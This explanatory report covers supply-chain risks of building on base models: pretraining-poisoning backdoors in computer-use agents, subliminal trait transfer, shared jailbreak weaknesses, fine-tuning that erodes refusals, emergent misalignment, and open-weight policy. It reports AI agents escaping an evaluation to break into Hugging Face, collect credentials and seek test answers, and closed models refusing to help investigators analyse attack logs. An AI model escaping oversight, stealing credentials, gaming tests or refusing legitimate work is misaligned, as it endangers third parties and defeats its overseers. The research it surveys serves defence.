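Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a different team from the one that developed LoRA, did test survival. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was text that could occur naturally on the target's computer, and the other was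 a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent:

| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, because the agent tried each task 32 times and one bad attempt counted as a success for the attacker. An agent that ran the command 2% of the time would score 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Still, an agent with many users makes many attempts, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

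The backdoor became more effective as the models grew, and clean training barely weakened it once it had emerged. For the largest model and the natural trigger, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The models rarely showed the backdoor straight after pretraining because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning had already removed part of it. On ordinary benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so these tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

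A poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 100 million tokens here, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still occasionally ran the attacker's command at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Both teams put the poisoned text directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an argument that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. If the same text reached several developers, a firm couldn't avoid the problem just by switching to another company's base model.

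### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on the mistakes in a teacher's answers, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up traits its training examples never mention. They told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, as described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). The trait passed between models with the same base, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

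A very simple model shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the model's output is w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The student has weights w. The teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that makes it like owls. For any input x, their outputs differ by d·x. One step of training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

η(d·x)x

where η is a small positive number. To find out whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d in the same way, which gives η(d·x)². A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever the example is about.

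This rule holds only approximately in real networks. The same weight may also have a different effect in two networks with different base models, so copying one network's numbers won't necessarily give the other a preference for owls.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, though it can occur without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. After training on them, a student with the same base model chose cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student chose cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

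Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models. They counted a trait as passed on only if the student showed it more strongly than every comparison student whose teacher lacked the trait. This happened in 97% of trials when teacher and student had the same base model, and in 19% when the two models had started pretraining with different random weights and read the data in a different order. In the trials that met this test, the median increase in the student's preference was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 without one.

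The effect also disappears easily. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. It largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, found it with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that a small number of tokens carry most of the signal, and that leaving them out of training mostly prevents the transfer.

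More harmful traits can pass between models in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which API customers seldom see in full. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

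Hidden preferences pass between model families more easily in ordinary text than in numbers. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a Gemma 3 "teacher" model to favour a person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but "student" models from other families still picked it up from the remaining answers. When the teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, the preference showed in 96% of tests of a Qwen student and 74% of tests of a Llama student, but in only 6% of tests of Gemma 4, a newer model from the teacher's family. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction never showed it.

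Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of screening or rewriting the training data, including having another model paraphrase every answer. None reliably stopped the transfer, though audits of the finished models sometimes caught it. Mixing in clean data helped, because the effect depended on the share of tainted examples, not their number. A firm that distils a model it doesn't fully trust therefore has to test the distilled model as well as check the training data.

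### Attacks that work on many models

Some inherited weaknesses matter only when someone tries to exploit them. For example, an attacker may look for wording that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. If the same wording works on many companies' systems, the attacker has much less work to do.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this risk:

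systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct attacks that compromises a given share of the models ÷ number of models

Suppose one attack works on three of four models, and another works only on the fourth. Compromising all four takes two attacks, so the measure is 2/4 = 0.5. Compromising three of them takes only one attack, so the measure for that share is 1/4 = 0.25. If each model required its own attack, the measure for all four would be 4/4 = 1. A low value means that many models have the same weaknesses.

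The researchers took two pools of language models and fine-tuned every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. They then fine-tuned them all again on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. At each stage, they searched for attacks using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool, with the robustness measure in brackets:

| Pool | Original models | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
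|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 (0.68) | 4.07 (0.51) | 3.82 (0.48) |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 (0.54) | 3.07 (0.51) | 1.73 (0.29) |

The paper identifies the second teacher as Claude Opus 4.6 in its main results, but as Opus 4.5 in its introduction and parts of the appendix.

The fall in both pools fits the idea that a shared teacher gives its students shared weaknesses. But the pools were small, and a single automated classifier decided which answers were harmful. The search may also have missed attacks that work on more models, in which case the true numbers are lower.

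It is also hard to tell how much of the fall came from sharing a teacher, because fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's safeguards, and weaker models take fewer attacks to compromise. A fairer comparison would include a pool in which each model learned from a different teacher. Two other tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give some evidence that sharing a teacher has an effect beyond weakening individual models. In a pool of ten small language models, the models' individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3%, while the systemic measure, for 85% of the pool, fell by 15.0%. With 20 simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, a shared teacher reduced the number of attacks needed without noticeably weakening the individual networks.

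### Inherited repairs

Improvements to a base model can spread in the same ways as flaws. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research from 2021 in which reducing a base model's bias also reduced the bias of models adapted from it. Draganov and colleagues cite work showing that filtering the pretraining data can change how a model behaves later.

Useful skills can pass through unrelated data too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count the letters in a phrase with 95.2% accuracy. A student model trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the same task. Resistance to attack could in principle spread this way, but researchers have studied inherited flaws far more than inherited repairs.

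A repair also takes longer to reach some users than others. If the owner of a closed model fixes a fault, API customers get the repaired version as soon as the owner switches them to it. A firm that has fine-tuned a downloaded model keeps the fault until it repeats the fine-tuning on the repaired version. It may not know it needs to, especially if its model is several generations removed from the original. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, point out that public model libraries often have no reliable way to verify which model another came from.

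### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in models they controlled. Their experiments show that a downstream system can inherit a backdoor, but not how often this happens in practice.

There is more evidence from real models about bias. Itzhak and colleagues found inherited patterns in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made. Vo and colleagues tested two commercial models. For 77.7% of their requests, Claude Sonnet 5 kept repeating one answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 54.5%. Most of these tendencies were shallow. Researchers would need earlier versions of the models to find out which ones came from pretraining.

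Companies do build products in ways that could pass on a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. Its developers continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, fine-tuned the model briefly and then used reinforcement learning on a large scale. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left some of the planted behaviour in place.

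Nothing in their study suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but a company in Cursor's position would find it hard to rule one out. Neither good benchmark scores nor a matching file hash would show that the model is clean. Even a complete list of known incidents would be little help in estimating how common backdoors are, because a model whose trigger nobody has used behaves just like a clean one.

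## What happens to a model's safeguards when anyone can adapt it?

Anyone who can change a model's weights can weaken its safeguards, and people sometimes do so by accident. Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later fine-tuning can undo this training while leaving the model's abilities intact. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version, but nobody can recall weights after release.

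### Why refusals wear off

A model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of pretraining data, and safety training mainly changes how readily it uses that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous usually still has the information in its weights, so a small change can be enough to make the model reveal it. Teaching the same information to a model that never had it would take a large amount of text. The paper reports that further training could consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps.

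*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, though deliberate attempts weakened them more.

Suppose the complaint-sorting firm fine-tunes a model on 5,000 polite replies to customers. None of the examples involves a request the model should refuse, so the data does not reinforce refusals, and the adjustments that improve the replies may weaken them. The firm would probably test the model on complaints and miss the change. This kind of training is more likely to affect refusals than planted behaviours, because refusals depend on how the model responds to ordinary requests.

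Newer protections have had the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The models then gave toxic or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, the effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's coding models. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the flawed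 code as educational.

The educational examples suggest that flawed code alone doesn't cause the change. One explanation is that the model comes to imitate the kind of assistant that would give such answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that a model can fit the examples more easily by changing its general persona than by learning a rule limited to code.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones, which is a problem for small teams because subtle mistakes are harder to find in a dataset.

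However, these datasets contained only bad answers, while a firm's records would normally include just some. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the effect varied from one test question to another.

Fine-tuning can still make newer models less aligned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 all scored lower on alignment after training on insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's API and the Qwen models with LoRA on Tinker, and small teams can use both services.

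Further training can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding examples, it still misbehaved on two of the eight, though not often. A firm that tested its repaired model only with everyday questions would probably conclude the repair had worked.

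### What the owner of an API can do

These accidents can also happen with models offered through an API, because some owners let customers fine-tune them, but the owner can respond. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and whose release the company could not have reversed.

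The owner of an API can also see what customers ask for, block requests with a filter outside the model, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Anthropic, for example, analysed malicious users' requests and found that the techniques they asked about distinguished the most dangerous users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter with the weights, but users don't have to run it.

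Some people remove a model's safeguards and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that adapting the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, which limits who can misuse them. But one capable person can modify a model and pass it on to many others.

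Companies that host large open-weight models for many users can restore some control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could work with these hosts to monitor use. This monitoring wouldn't cover anyone who runs a model privately.

### The marginal-risk test

The fact that people can misuse a model doesn't show how much harm its release does, because they may have other ways to do the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to that from closed models, web search and other existing technology. Their test has six steps:

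1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make them wrong.

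How much a model's release adds depends on which models it is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI. Other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The release therefore made nearly the same ability as the closed model's available without supervision, but it added little to what anyone could already download.

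The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that judging each release against the last one can hide a growing risk. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though each release stays within a 5% limit. This method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

### Sexual images, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Open models have clearly added to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software already made such images possible, but open image models let people with no special skill produce them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable and the defences weak, partly because many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

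In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with such models, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same technology.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Some broke into systems or put services out of action.

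The NCSC said that none of the vulnerabilities was new. The main change was speed. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* quotes its warning that attackers can now take minutes to find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC added that basic security practices still work. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the agency has also seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of developing their own.

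Familiar attacks can do more damage when they become faster and cheaper, so the marginal risk is no longer as low as it seemed in 2024. How much open models contribute is less clear, because the rise coincided with the appearance of free automated attack tools and attackers could also get models through the resellers. Without open models, some attackers would probably have switched to resold access, which may cost more and which a model's owner can cut off.

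The best experiment on biological weapons found no clear effect of AI access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI, which included leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

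So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results hint at a modest benefit from AI. A higher share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

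AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Results on computer tasks may therefore overstate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested closed models, but their results bear on open ones too. The tested models dated from mid-2025, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so people can probably now download models at least as capable as those in the trial. The results suggest those models alone wouldn't turn many novices into competent virologists. They don't show what experts could do with the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case.

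Some defences don't depend on the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked the US Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used in biological weapons. The screening would apply whether a buyer had used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

If a model never learned something dangerous, later training has no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering potentially harmful biology text out of the pretraining data. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining set. A more selective version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining.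 Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the excluded biology, but not measurably worse on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood.

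That is still less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone with the resources to fine-tune a model could train it on more tokens than they did. They suspect good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The text in their test came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, so the results may not hold for a leading model. Casper and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

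Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its training data. Toxic language requires no such knowledge, and filtering has done little to prevent it. Cybersecurity is also difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and removing it could make a model less useful to both.

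A downstream developer can't add this kind of protection later, because the upstream developer has to choose the data before pretraining. It is also hard to know when a model is safe enough to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that tests of open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning are uncommon, and that researchers don't yet know how to rigorously estimate the worst case.

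### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. More than 270 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, eventually signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition, leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers and creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.

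Hugging Face needed such a model that summer, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that commercial American models refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept exposed credentials in-house. The owner of a closed model could offer verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a firm would need to arrange that access before an attack.

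Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that limits on weights would also hurt researchers adapting a model to study rare diseases, start-ups serving neglected languages, and safety researchers who need to inspect models. The projects that adapted base models to African languages, for instance, needed the weights. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that open models protect countries against a foreign government cutting off their access overnight.

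Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because wrongdoers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Since nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are released, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

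Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.ai, also favour caution before release. They argue that warning signs in an open-weight model's tests should trigger action at a lower level of capability than in a closed model's, because its developer can't rely even partly on monitoring and restricted access, as a closed model's owner can.

Both sides have commercial interests. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Hugging Face distributes them, while cheap open models put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

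The two sides agree on a good deal. The letter's signatories accept that modified weights are difficult to trace or reverse, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree mainly over whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably differs between fields. A model that finds a software flaw can also help someone fix it, and the repair may take only days, whereas a vaccine designed with a model's help must still be tested, manufactured and distributed.

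When the danger is uncertain, the fact that an open release cannot be undone is a strong argument for waiting, because a developer that holds a model back can still release it later. But if other developers' open models reach the same level within months, one company's restraint only delays the risk. How much the delay helps depends on whether defenders use it, for example to fix the old weaknesses behind the attacks that the NCSC reported.

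## What happens when a base model is withdrawn, changed or cut off?

A firm that uses a base model through an API can lose it within hours. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, and the one meant for general use stayed off for almost three weeks. A firm that holds a model's weights can keep running it as long as it has the hardware, but the developer may stop releasing better versions, and governments may discourage or restrict the model's use. Either kind of firm can move its prompts, documents and tests to another model, but not its fine-tuned weights.

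### Outages, retirements and price rises

Most interruptions have ordinary causes. Four cases from 2025 show the range:

| Event | Date | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at OpenAI | 10 June | None | Errors in ChatGPT and the API for much of the day |
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API | 14 July | Three months | Developers had to move to another model |
| Anthropic cut most of its direct supply to Windsurf, a coding tool | June | Less than five days | Windsurf had to find other sources of Claude |
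| Technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse | August to early September | None | One fault misdirected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A customer can therefore lose a supplier over a deal unrelated to how it uses the model.

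A drop in quality is harder to notice than an outage, because the program still gets an answer. The complaint-sorting firm would spot an outage at once, but might take weeks to notice that billing complaints were being sorted as delivery complaints. It could catch this sooner by testing the model every week on the same few hundred labelled complaints.

Price rises matter mainly to heavy users. In June 2025, Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens. Sorting 10,000 complaints with twenty examples in each prompt takes about 21 million input tokens, so the firm's input bill would have risen from $3.15 to $6.30. A coding tool that sent a thousand times as many tokens would have cost an extra $3,150 to run.

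A second supplier greatly reduces downtime. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² × 8,760 hours). This shared downtime will be longer if both rent computers from the same cloud company.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone, including American customers, to be sure of complying. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that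 the US government had never before taken such sweeping measures against foreign use of an American company's models.

Officials feared that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it was shown had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. Customers received no warning.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that it would now fall back on another model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A company that had tested its coding prompts on Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test them again in July.

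The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department could reimpose them if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, so many Fable 5 customers couldn't have switched to it.

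Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though Cohere stands to gain if customers leave its American rivals.

Most business use of Claude could probably continue, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic, even after its return.

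Government customers nearly lost Claude for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic won a court order blocking a ban on government use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No supplier can switch off a model that a firm runs on its own computers. But the firm first has to download the weights, usually from Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

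According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software. This let them run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of internal computers over a weekend. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its models.

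Nolan reports that an independent review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents took part over seven days. Agents had also been exchanging messages about how to cheat on a test of hacking skills. According to a later account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggested that they contained challenges and solutions from such tests. The agents were probably looking for the answers.

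Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models, and its own software packages were clean. But if the agents had altered a popular model, thousands of firms might have downloaded it before anyone noticed. A firm can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the weights and recording the file's hash. The copy also lets it keep working if the site goes down. These steps wouldn't help if someone had altered the file before the firm first downloaded it, unless the developer had published the correct hash elsewhere.

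Nolan's August newsletter mentions reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The deal would give the leading maker of AI chips control of the main distributor of open weights.

### Political limits on Chinese models

Schneier says the break-in would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had been responsible. Western firms that build on Chinese open-weight models face a political risk largely unrelated to how well those models work.

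It is hard to say how many firms this affects. In Ramp's data, 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. The 6.1% includes users of American open models and leaves out firms that run Chinese models on their own machines, so it is only a rough guide.

Some of the firms are large and use the models for important work. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Qwen. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, a task it previously used Claude for, and the legal-software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

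US officials have considered several ways to discourage this. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, and in July 2026 officials were weighing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by distilling American models. By mid-October the government had not added any to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

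The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company, so a listing wouldn't obviously stop an American firm from running weights it had already downloaded. ChinaTechNews may therefore overstate the effect when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology.

In November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters report carried by NDTV called it a "name and shame" campaign and said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The government had still not imposed a general restriction on American companies' use of Chinese models.

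Downloaded weights would still work after a ban, but a bank or a listed company would almost certainly obey it. Procurement limits could have a similar effect on a firm that sells software to federal agencies, while leaving its competitors free to use Qwen.

Developers' commercial terms can also limit what people do with open weights. Nolan reports that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from services using Kimi K3 on their clouds. If the cloud companies agreed, their customers might pay part of that share.

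### The chip rule and the next generation of models

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may do more than the debate over a ban to limit which Chinese models Western firms can build on. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in other countries, which avoided the controls on shipping those chips to China. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide Chinese-owned companies with large amounts of this computing power.

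Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single data centre.

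If 760 H100s ran all year, they would provide about 6.7 million chip-hours, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Training Grok 4 on them would have taken about 37 years. Without a licence, Chinese companies can still rent enough chips abroad to fine-tune almost any model, but not enough to train a leading one.

Data centres that already provide more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the government will decide each case separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power from overseas providers. If it loses all of that access, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese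 AI model development*. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around mid-2027.

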